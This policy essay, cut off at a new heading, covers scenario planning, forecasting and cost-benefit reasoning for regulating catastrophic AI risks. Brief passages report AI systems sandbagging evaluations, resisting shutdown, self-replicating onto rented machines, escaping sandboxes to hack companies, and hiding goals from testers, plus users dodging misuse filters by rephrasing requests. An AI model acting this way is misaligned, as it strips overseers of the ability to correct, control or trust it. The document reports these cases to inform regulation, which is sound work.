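# Scenario planning and forecasting for the regulation of catastrophic AI risks

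## The risks in question and why rules must be prepared early

Scenario planners describe several possible futures and check how a policy would fare in each. Forecasters assign probabilities to particular events and later check how accurate they were. Governments now use both methods to prepare rules for artificial intelligence, because many scientists and some AI companies warn that the technology could contribute to a catastrophe. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) takes that word to mean widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

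Much of the shared evidence comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February. World leaders asked for the series at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report describes evidence and makes no policy recommendations.

### Three risks

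Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very difficult or impossible. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, to manage its servers. The agent copies itself to rented machines in several countries and keeps running after the company shuts down the original. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for such an outcome: the system can undermine oversight, it tends to use that ability, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The tendency can arise without malice. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a different goal from the one they intended, and training had not revealed the difference.

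Writers use "loss of control" for problems of very different severity. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reviewed 130 works and found that some counted failures that already occur, while others meant only failures of machines far beyond today's. It extracted 12 scenarios and sorted them into three degrees by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). A "deviation" causes harm below the level that US agencies would call a national event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very expensive, but possible. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. The definition given above covers the bounded and strict degrees. If legislators don't specify the degree, the resulting duty could cover every misbehaving chatbot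 or almost nothing.

AI-assisted biological misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to help make or release a disease agent or toxin. The typical worry is that a hostile person with little training, who would otherwise have given up after a failed laboratory procedure, asks a chatbot what went wrong and carries on. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the difference between what that person can do with the system and without it. The same help is valuable to someone developing a vaccine, so the capability is dual-use. Chin therefore treats the model's capability as the hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and distinguishes it from the event (a release) and the consequence (injury and death).

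AI-assisted cyber offence is the use of AI to find weaknesses in computer systems, write attack code or carry out an intrusion. A criminal group might use a model to find an unknown flaw in the control software of a regional electricity network, then cut the power and demand a ransom. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in their operations. They could not establish whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, since better detection would also increase the number of attacks recorded. Only the most extreme attacks, such as those that shut down a country's power or hospitals for weeks, are low-probability risks.

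Such extremes are improbable in any one year because several things have to happen in succession. A would-be biological attacker needs the intent, the knowledge, the equipment, the regulated materials and a procedure that works. If each had a one-in-four chance (an invented figure) and the steps were independent, the whole sequence would have about one chance in a thousand. If an AI system then doubled the odds on three of the five, the sequence would be eight times as likely, or about one in 130. Probabilities this small are hard to measure and can change quickly, possibly without any incident to alert people to the change.

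The impact is high because the harm spreads or cannot be undone. Pathogens pass from person to person, and one flawed program may run on millions of machines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a common national security formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. It argues that AI may raise all three at once by strengthening attackers, adding opaque systems in which faults go unnoticed, and shortening the time for a response.

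Experts disagree about whether catastrophic AI risks should be called "low probability". Some consider catastrophic loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others think human extinction is a real possibility. Even a low annual probability adds up, so a 1 percent chance each year comes to about 26 percent over thirty years.

### Scenario, forecast, risk estimate and plan

People who work on these dangers produce four different things, which readers often confuse. The following example, in which all figures are invented, involves a model that finds software flaws better than human experts do.

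The writer of a scenario supposes that the model exists and describes what could happen next. For example, a developer might finish it in March, thieves might copy it in May, and in June hospitals in three countries might lose their records before software makers can repair the flaws. The writer does not claim that these events are likely. The scenario is useful if an official reads it and realises that nobody in the ministry has the authority to order emergency repairs.

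A forecast is a claim that others can check. A forecaster might say there is a 30 percent chance that an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can run or alter it) will outscore the best human team in a named competition before the end of 2027. One outcome cannot prove that forecast wrong, but about thirty out of a hundred forecasts made at 30 percent should come true. A conditional forecast adds an assumption. For example, the forecaster might say that if that model appears, there is a 10 percent chance that someone will use it to cut the power to a million people within a year.

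A risk estimate combines likelihood and harm. Multiplying the two forecasts gives a 3 percent chance of the blackout by this route. If the damage would be $20 billion, the expected loss is $600 million, which a finance ministry can compare with the cost of prevention. But the damage figure may rest on much thinner evidence than the probabilities, and readers can't tell from the expected loss alone which of the inputs was a guess.

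A plan sets out who will do what if a given event occurs. For example, if testers confirm that a model has a dangerous ability, the plan might require the developer to inform a named agency within a day, give the model first to the companies that maintain widely used software, and delay general release for sixty days. A plan can be sound even if the forecast was wrong, and officials who forecast accurately may still have nobody on duty to take the developer's call.

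This example became real in 2026. *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports that the US government had Anthropic, a leading AI developer, restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

### Controls on models and controls elsewhere

A model-level control is a requirement on an AI model or on its developer. The main kinds are these:

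- Before release, testers measure whether the model can do dangerous things, and "red teams" play the attacker and look for ways to make it misbehave. Some models can now tell a test from real use. In experiments some have scored lower than usual when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions.
- Misuse filters screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block requests for help with, say, a weapon. Users can still sometimes get round them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps.
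- Security of the weights protects the trained parameters, or "weights", from theft. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model out of the developer's sight and try to strip out its safeguards.
- Under staged access, a developer gives the model to a small vetted group before the public. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 in 2026, at the US government's request.
- The operator keeps the ability to shut the model down. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created, reports laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid shutdown.

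Other controls apply to the services and infrastructure that an attacker or a runaway AI system would have to go through. Companies that make synthetic DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences before shipping it. Grid operators can isolate their control computers and keep manual backups. These measures work regardless of which model, if any, the attacker used. This matters most for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release.

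Outside controls also have gaps. DNA screening does nothing against a cyberattack, whereas a developer can extend a model's filters to many subjects at once. Loss of control has no obvious equivalent of the DNA order, a single purchase that somebody can inspect. The closest may be Apollo Research's proposal to limit where people deploy a system, which tools it can reach and what it has permission to do. These limits don't require anyone to determine first how capable the system is. Bengio and colleagues call combining many imperfect layers "defence-in-depth". The Federation of American Scientists also wants both kinds of control, and adds that resilience should not become an excuse for neglecting risks that developers could have prevented at the source.

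A government can order a stronger power grid without knowing what next year's models will do, so it can write that kind of rule earlier than a model-level control. For a model-level control, someone has to name the capability, choose a test for it and set the threshold at which the duty begins, and these choices are guesswork until a model with the capability exists.

### The timing problem and the evidence dilemma

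Major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and bring into force, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace held through a three-year legislative process, leading systems could complete such tasks roughly 35 to 500 times longer by the end, and the new law would apply to systems that nobody had seen when lawmakers began.

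Rules can miss later technical advances. For example, some governments made certain duties depend on training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Developers have since learned to improve results by letting a model calculate for longer while it answers, which a threshold on training compute alone does not capture.

Evidence of harm emerges more slowly than the capabilities do. Directly measuring how much a chatbot helps a novice make a weapon could violate treaties and national security law, so researchers often test harmless stand-in tasks and disagree about what the results mean. Developers also keep much of what they know about their training data and internal tests private. For the worst outcomes, there might be no conclusive proof until the catastrophe has happened.

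Bengio and colleagues call the resulting position the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. In computer security, for example, defenders look for flaws with the same tools as attackers, so a hasty, broad ban on the ability to find them would slow down repairs. Waiting is difficult when the possible harm is severe, as with biological weapons. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons, so they added safeguards without proof either way.

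The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, stresses the danger of delay, warning that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

The two errors are probably not equally easy to correct. A parliament can amend a clumsy testing rule, even if the firms and agencies that have adapted to it resist, but nobody can recall published model weights or a released pathogen. This is a good reason to prepare early, but it does not settle how strict the rules should be, since a badly drawn rule could drive work towards less careful developers and also be hard to reverse. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking of any proposal whether the evidence is likely to arrive before the risk is locked in,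 and whether anyone can produce it sooner. Officials can also prepare a rule without imposing it yet, by drafting the duties, choosing the tests and training the inspectors now, and letting the duties begin only when a sign specified in advance appears.

By December 2026, events had visibly moved ahead of the published evidence. More than a billion people were using conversational AI every week, and developers were running agents that could carry out long tasks, including intrusions into computer systems, without a person directing each step. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control and that nobody had reported a cyberattack that was autonomous from start to finish. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that by August 2026 agents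 at both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In a speech at the UN Security Council on 23 September, Bengio described agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had tried to evade detection. These incidents were probably deviations on Apollo Research's scale, well short of a catastrophe, but the attack by OpenAI's agents came in July, five months after the report was published.

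## Theory: choosing rules when probabilities are unreliable

A rule against a rare catastrophe is worth having if the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe in any one year, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that the rule removes, and *C* the yearly cost of the rule. The rule pays if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

The left side is the expected loss, calculated as in the blackout example, multiplied by the share of it that the rule would prevent. Firms can usually tell a ministry roughly what compliance would cost them. Nobody can estimate *p* with similar confidence, and for AI risks, experts' estimates differ so much that whether the inequality holds can depend on which estimate is used.

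### How ordinary disagreement reverses the answer

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI-assisted outbreak would cost $1 trillion and that a rule costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk. In one survey of experts, the lower quartile for the annual probability was 0.005 percent (a quarter of the experts answered that or less), the median was 0.3 percent and the upper quartile was 1 percent. At these probabilities, the rule would prevent an average annual loss of $25 million, $1.5 billion and $5 billion respectively. It would therefore cost 40 times as much as it saves at the lowest probability, but save five times its cost at the highest. The rule breaks even at a probability of 0.2 percent a year, which is well within the range of the middle half of the experts' answers.

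The textbook approach is to average the estimates. Giving the three figures equal weight produces a probability of 0.435 percent and a yearly benefit of about $2.2 billion, so the rule passes the cost-benefit test. But the 1 percent estimate supplies more than three quarters of that average. If it were 0.1 percent instead, the benefit would drop to $675 million, below the cost. The average therefore depends mostly on how worried the most worried experts are and on who chose the panel.

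The share of risk the rule removes is almost as uncertain. If the rule removes only a tenth of the risk instead of half, because attackers can easily switch to another model, the break-even probability rises to 1 percent.

### Fat tails

The example also assumes a single size of outbreak. If outbreaks that cause ten times the loss are a hundred times less likely, each larger size class adds only a tenth as much to the expected loss as the class below it, and an analyst can soon stop adding larger classes. If they are only ten times less likely, every class adds the same amount, and the total grows without limit. A distribution has a "fat tail" when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as their size increases, and in the second case it falls so slowly that the expected loss is infinite.

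The economist Martin Weitzman thought that rare catastrophes tend to produce such tails. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) notes that analysts must estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Their uncertainty about the spread makes extreme outcomes more probable than if the spread were known. More data helps with the middle of the distribution but much less with extremes that lie outside all experience. He also makes the standard assumption that each remaining dollar matters more to people as they become poorer, without limit. As disasters get worse, their probability then falls more slowly than the value of the losses rises, so the expected value of preventing them becomes infinite.

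Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. An analyst can make the answer finite by capping the possible loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which is in effect the value a society puts on its own survival.

One objection to Weitzman's principle is that it would justify any precaution against anything. He raised this himself, asking whether the principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally". He proposed asking, case by case, whether existing knowledge limits how bad the damage could be or establishes how likely it is. For large asteroids, astronomers know something about orbits and past collisions, so the probability is fairly well established, and it is tiny. For genetically modified crops, countless mutations have already occurred in nature, which gives some reason to think that artificial genes won't overrun wild species. He saw no comparable reassurance for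 climate change. This test is more useful today than the ranking of risks he gave in 2009. He listed pandemics, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems" among perhaps half a dozen other candidates, but judged them less critical than climate change, on what he admitted might be little more than intuition.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the infinite result needs very strong assumptions. In his simplified version, *c* is the consumption left after a disaster, and the probability of *c* being near zero behaves like *c* raised to the power *k*, where a small *k* means a fat tail. The value people put on consumption behaves like *c* to the power 1 − *α*, where *α* measures their aversion to risk. The expected value is finite only if *k* + 2 − *α* is greater than zero. It is finite with *k* = 1.5 and *α* = 2.5 but not with *k* = 1 and *α*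 = 3.5, so a fat tail alone doesn't make the expected value infinite. A society with the preferences Weitzman assumed would also, absurdly, pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one with a million zeros after the decimal point.

Nordhaus suggests testing whether the most extreme events change a decision. A planner deciding how far to build from an earthquake fault can start with the quake expected once in 100 years, then repeat the calculation for rarer and larger ones. If the best distance soon stops changing, the rarest quakes don't affect the decision. In the outbreak example, adding a $10 trillion outbreak and a $100 trillion outbreak (close to a year of world output), each a tenth as likely as the one before, triples the rule's benefit. The benefit rises to $4.5 billion at the median probability but only $75 million at the lowest, still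 far short of the cost. Someone who accepts the lowest estimate could justify the rule only by assuming that extreme outbreaks are much more likely than this, or by valuing human survival beyond lost output.

He also points out that the dismal theorem contains no policies. A terrible outcome should influence the choice of a rule only if the rule changes the probability of that outcome. If the worst outbreaks would come from state laboratories that have no use for commercial chatbots, those outbreaks are no reason to adopt a rule on chatbots. Precautions can also make some catastrophes more likely or more severe. A rule that kept a capable model from vaccine researchers might make a natural pandemic worse.

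### Deciding without a single probability

One alternative is the minimax regret rule, under which a government picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs. The table adds an invented light rule to the outbreak example, which costs $200 million a year and removes a fifth of the risk.

| Regret, in $ billion a year | If the probability is 0.005% | If it is 0.3% | If it is 1% | Largest regret |
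|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Light rule | 0.19 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Full rule | 0.975 | 0 | 0 | 0.975 |

If the true figure is 0.005 percent, the full rule costs $1 billion and saves $25 million, leaving the country $975 million worse off than with no rule. If the true figure is 1 percent, having no rule means giving up a net gain of $4 billion. The full rule has the smallest worst-case regret, so a regulator using this criterion would choose it without having to judge which figure is most likely.

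The result depends on which columns someone chose to include. Without the 1 percent column, the largest regrets become $500 million for no rule, $190 million for the light rule and $975 million for the full rule, so the light rule is chosen because its largest regret is the smallest. People who disagreed about probabilities may now disagree about which futures to include. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) lists related defects that the statistician L. J. Savage recognised in his own rule: it can react too strongly to improbable disasters, it ignores how many people hold a view, and participants can manipulate it by misstating their beliefs.

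Lempert and his co-authors at the research organisation RAND developed a more elaborate method, robust decision making, for cases of "deep uncertainty", in which analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the outcomes are or how to value them. The best strategy for one forecast may do badly in all the others, so analysts use the method to look for a strategy that does reasonably well across many plausible futures and by the standards of people with different values.

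The analysts first list what the government can do, what it can't control, how the two interact and how the parties would measure success. For an AI rule, the actions might include testing before release and screening DNA orders. The uncertainties might include the number of attackers and the speed at which open-weight models catch up, and the measures might be lives, cost and delay to medical research. A computer then combines these into hundreds to millions of scenarios. The analysts propose a strategy and have the computer search for futures in which it fails. If testing before release fails whenever an open-weight model matches the tested one within three months, for example, the analysts might add DNA screening and search again. When they can't remove a weakness, they describe it to the decision-makers and calculate how probable the bad futures would have to be for another strategy to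 be better.

After that last step, officials need only agree on whether the probability is above or below 0.2 percent, rather than that it is 0.3 percent. This is an easier question, although the experts in the outbreak example would still disagree about it.

When Lempert and colleagues tried the method on global sustainable development, no fixed near-term strategy proved robust, and they settled on an adaptive one. They concede that there is no accepted standard for judging whether a set of scenarios is good enough. They advise including doubtful futures, because omitting a possible future can do more damage than including an impossible one. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but if the final choice depends on the worst regret, a far-fetched scenario can decide it. Analysts therefore have to recheck the scenarios that drive the result and discard any that are implausible. *Capability-Based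 Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) begins to apply the method to AI emergencies.

### Adaptive pathways and signposts

A related method came out of Dutch water management, where planners were tired of revising their plans each time climatologists issued new scenarios. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set it out in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013). Planners first ask under what conditions a policy would stop working, then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive. For example, they may know that one flood defence can cope with a sea-level rise of one metre and another with two, without knowing when the sea will reach either height.

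Applied to an AI rule, with invented details, the steps would run as follows:

1. Officials state the objective in terms that they can measure. They might decide that no widely available model should give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.
2. They identify the point at which the present policy fails. Misuse filters work while the capable models run on their developers' computers, and stop working once an open-weight model has the same ability.
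3. They list the actions that could take over, such as compulsory DNA screening or larger stocks of protective equipment, and work out where each of those would fail in turn.
4. They draw the possible sequences as a map, rather like a metro map, and mark where choosing one line closes off another.
5. They take the first steps now, including cheap ones that keep later options open, such as passing the legal power to require screening without yet using it.
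6. They choose signposts (signs to monitor) and a trigger value for each, at which the next action begins.

A trigger has to leave enough time for the action it sets off. Suppose open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months and compulsory screening takes eighteen months to set up. If a government waits until a closed model shows the dangerous ability, screening will start a year after open-weight models have it. The government needs an earlier trigger, perhaps a lower score on a test of that ability, and will have to accept some false alarms.

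Haasnoot and her colleagues met a similar difficulty in planning for rivers. Extreme floods and droughts are so rare that they reveal a trend too late, although they are the most natural signposts because they are the harms that the policy exists to prevent. An AI plan that strengthens controls after the first mass-casualty attack would also respond too late. The Dutch government uses the approach in its national Delta Programme, and planners for the Thames estuary have used similar ideas. Water is easier to plan for than AI, though, because sea levels rise slowly and nobody has a commercial reason to misreport them.

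### The argument about timing

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in 1980. A government can easily change the course of a young technology but doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and change is expensive. The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe for AI is similar.

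Economists add that when a decision is hard to undo and better information is coming, being able to decide later has value. Opponents of early regulation argue that rules are hard to undo, while supporters argue that the technology is. Which side this reasoning favors therefore depends largely on which of the two is easier to reverse.

In the outbreak example, with equal weight on the three probabilities, the full rule yields an average net gain of $1.175 billion a year. A government that learned the true probability would drop the rule in the lowest case and gain $1.5 billion a year on average, so the knowledge is worth $325 million a year. Even so, if repeal is easy and the evidence will arrive either way, the government does better to adopt the rule now than to wait, and to repeal it if the lowest probability proves right. Waiting can be better if adoption involves large costs that repeal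 would not recover, or if the rule itself would stop the evidence from arriving.

The opposite delay, holding back the technology, is the subject of a model by two economists at MIT. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched cannot go back, and the damage is proportional to how good the technology has become. A sector should switch once

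gain this year > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × (loss if the sector cannot switch back)

Here *μ* is the current estimated probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and *η* is the probability that the sector is stuck. In the numerical example, *μ* starts at 20 percent and the average wait for a disaster is twenty years. Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that none is coming, so Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence) lowers *μ* to about 8 percent after twenty such years and about 3 percent after forty.

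In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best course is to adopt a new technology in the least dangerous sectors first and in the rest gradually. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate exceeds the old one's by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if the advantage is 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the possible damage grows along with the technology, and because a short delay matters little when the future benefits are so large. This result holds only where the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. Where the damage is smaller, faster progress favours faster adoption. Private firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. A government can improve matters by taxing use of the technology or by keeping the most dangerous sectors closed to it until a set date.

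The figures of 40 and 60 years are not advice, and the two economists urge caution. The exercise is useful because it exposes its premises, some of which fit frontier AI badly.

Waiting is useful only if society learns about the risks in the meantime. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, years without a disaster are evidence of safety because the rate at which a disaster would arrive stays the same. But developers replace frontier AI models every few months, and a safe year with the old ones is weak evidence about successors with new capabilities. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover the dangers mainly through use, limited trials would be better than a halt.

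The case for caution depends on mistakes being hard to reverse. Nobody can recall published weights, so the case is stronger for open-weight release than in the theoretical model, where some sectors can still switch back.

Slower adoption has to reduce the harm. That is plausible for dangers that grow with dependence, such as a fault in software that runs many power stations. It is much less plausible for biological misuse, where one attacker needs only one copy. For that danger, the relevant decision is who gets access, and the pace of adoption across the economy hardly matters.

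A delay also works only if someone can impose it. The planner in the model decides for every sector, but a real government controls only the developers within its reach. If a foreign laboratory publishes a comparable AI model six months later, the delay has gained six months and may have slowed software repairs.

Speed and openness therefore make it more important to decide before release, but they also shorten the time that any one government can gain by refusing to allow it.

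### Whether to demand evidence first

Much of the political argument is about the standard of proof. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argues that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" measures. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz first wanted to know what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems. The case for this caution about regulating is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. A restriction based on a mistaken fear does real harm, and people can assign a probability to almost any fear when there is no record of past catastrophes to check it against.

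Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answer that the available evidence is biased in one direction. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure. Firms that regulation would affect fund much of the research. Casper and his colleagues also object that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its writers. (A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations and said that the piece gave personal views.) They add that tobacco and fossil fuel interests spent decades calling for more research before any action. The parallel is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't show whether a particular AI risk is real, since people sometimes ask for more evidence because there isn't enough.

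Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for instance by forbidding a release, while process rules govern how they do it, for instance by making them register large models, assess risks, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Without a duty to document dangers, companies have a reason not to, since the documents could be used against them in court.

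They anticipate the objection that their fifteen proposed measures would burden developers, and reply that the largest companies have already promised to do several of them. This is less convincing for small developers, who have made no such promises and have fewer lawyers. Another objection is that reporting duties lead to heavier regulation later. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that evidence is supposed to influence lawmakers' decisions.

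The outbreak example partly supports the distinction. If reporting duties revealed which of the three probabilities was right, they would be worth up to $325 million a year even if they prevented nothing directly. They would probably reveal much less, because incident reports can show how often filters fail or how many users ask for dangerous help, but can't measure the frequency of an event that has never happened.

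By 2025 the two camps had moved closer together. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a *Science* article whose authors include many of the 2024 signatories, says that policy should both draw on evidence and help to generate it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to look for ways to produce it faster. The remaining dispute concerns measures that fall between paperwork and a ban, such as a test that a model must pass before release. Such a test is procedural in that it requires a report, but it is also highly substantive because a model that fails is withheld.

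### Resilience in place of restrictions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan proposed resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They defend the idea at more length in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee, and that this justifies unusual government powers, including power over what companies may release.

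Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms not yet demonstrated, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses the normal legislative process. They do not rule out such measures, but want a higher standard of justification for them. Their main objection is practical. Nuclear weapons controls could target enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hard to build a weapon without. The techniques for building AI models, however, are widely known, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To preserve this gap, a government would have to control open-weight publication, then access to hosted models, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers.

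Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen the defences an attacker has to get past. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and these tools were free to everyone. Defenders used them too, with better access to their own systems, and software became safer. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan favour DNA screening and the tracking of dangerous materials. In terms of robust decision making, such measures keep working in futures where model controls fail.

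One objection is that resilience is also slow to build. A hospital may need years to replace old computers, while the models improve in months. The two authors admit that earlier transitions were painful, that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They also admit that the US government has been poor at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. If a ministry is unlikely to deliver the better policy, a cruder one that it can carry out may be the right choice.

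Thompson's point about unforeseen abilities is also partly right, because defences protect only against attacks that somebody thought of. But tests before release have the same weakness, since they find only the abilities that the testers thought to look for.

One can favor resilience without thinking that AI is an ordinary technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects that premise but accepts that the policy conclusions drawn from it may be right, because defensive abilities must keep up with attackers'.

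Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. The value of that time depends on how defenders use it. At the median probability in the outbreak example, the expected loss is $250 million a month, so a six-month delay that blocked every attack would produce a one-time saving of $1.5 billion. If laboratories and DNA suppliers used those six months to set up screening that halved the risk, the screening would save another $1.5 billion every year afterward.

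## Scenario sets, risk registers and lists of government capabilities

Defenders can use extra time well only if someone has worked out beforehand what they will need. Britain is a useful example because its government has tried to do this in several ways at once. Its scientific advisers write scenarios for AI, while the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments, keeps a register of national risks and assesses the country's capacity to respond to them. These efforts are poorly connected, and catastrophic AI risks tend to be missed between them.

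### Building the scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the first set of AI scenarios, was produced in a rush. Officials and scientists wrote it in 2023 to inform the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, and published it in April 2025. They consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government.

The team began with 27 factors that seemed both important and hard to predict, such as whether AI systems would learn to improve themselves and whether the supply of chips would hold. It grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. For each, the team wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 2⁵, or 32, possible futures.

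To cut these down, the team used morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many variables that nobody can quantify. Analysts check whether each pair of outcomes could hold in the same world. Experts thought, for example, that countries would find it hard to cooperate on AI if anyone could obtain the best models. Ruling out a pair removes all eight futures that contain it. After the team removed the incoherent combinations, 13 futures remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. The other eight were also coherent, and nobody had judged them less likely.

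This procedure is better than asking a few clever people to imagine the future, because a critic can see which questions the team considered and look for combinations it left out. For example, none of the five futures scored above 3 out of 5 for international cooperation, so a rule that needs close cooperation could not succeed in any of them. The office deliberately left out mostly favourable futures. It assumed no new British policy so that officials could test their own ideas, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would require new policy. The set is therefore too pessimistic to use as a forecast.

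### The 2026 revision

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the first set on 15 June. The office separated job losses from the use of AI, which made six uncertainties, and rewrote all the stories. It again assumed no British policy response and gave no likelihoods. It scored the new futures as follows:

| Future in 2030 | Capability | Access to models | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
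|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative. A 1 for capability still means AI much better than the systems of mid-2026, and a 5 for security still leaves some malicious use. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and defences mostly keep up with attackers. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but many companies and countries have models near the best, criminals automate cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and operators occasionally lose control of a system. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same AI, which can do most of what a person working remotely can do. In Augmented Growth, people stay in charge of most tasks and allies agree on safety standards.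 In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate and unemployment reaches recession levels. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work, and the leading system, which runs critical infrastructure, has secretly acquired goals of its own.

An official could use the set to assess a rule that an independent body must test every frontier model before its release in Britain. In Slow Burn the rule is workable, though it may cost more than it saves. In Open Frontier it largely fails, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model and Western rules have little influence on Chinese developers. In Augmented Growth allied governments apply similar tests, but can't be sure that others do. In Transformation Economy Britain depends on two foreign companies and has little bargaining power. In Take-Off the most dangerous system would probably pass, since it hides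 its goals and nobody can verify its reasoning. The official would learn from this exercise that the rule needs support from measures that protect against untested models, such as screening DNA orders. Nobody has claimed that the five futures are equally likely, so the rule's success in two of them doesn't mean it has a 40 percent chance of success.

Users of the scenario set reintroduce judgements about likelihood when they choose which futures to study. The health department, whose adaptation the Government Office for Science presents as a model, assumed that AI would be advanced and dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier. That assumption is reasonable, but it also removed the future with the most widespread criminal misuse, which matters to hospitals because they are frequent targets of ransomware.

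The revised set also lacks a future that combines extremely capable AI with open weights at the frontier, the hardest case for any rule that relies on a developer's filters. In the first set, Unpredictable Advanced AI had the highest scores for both capability and open access. The office merged it into Take-Off, where leading developers have stopped publishing their models' weights. The revision's six two-way questions allow 64 combinations, but the office describes only how it sifted the original 32. Four of the five new futures are based on old ones. Officials who want to test a model-level control should add the missing case themselves, perhaps as the theft of a leading model, which the office listed among the first set's "wildcards", or unlikely shocks.

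### How the first set aged

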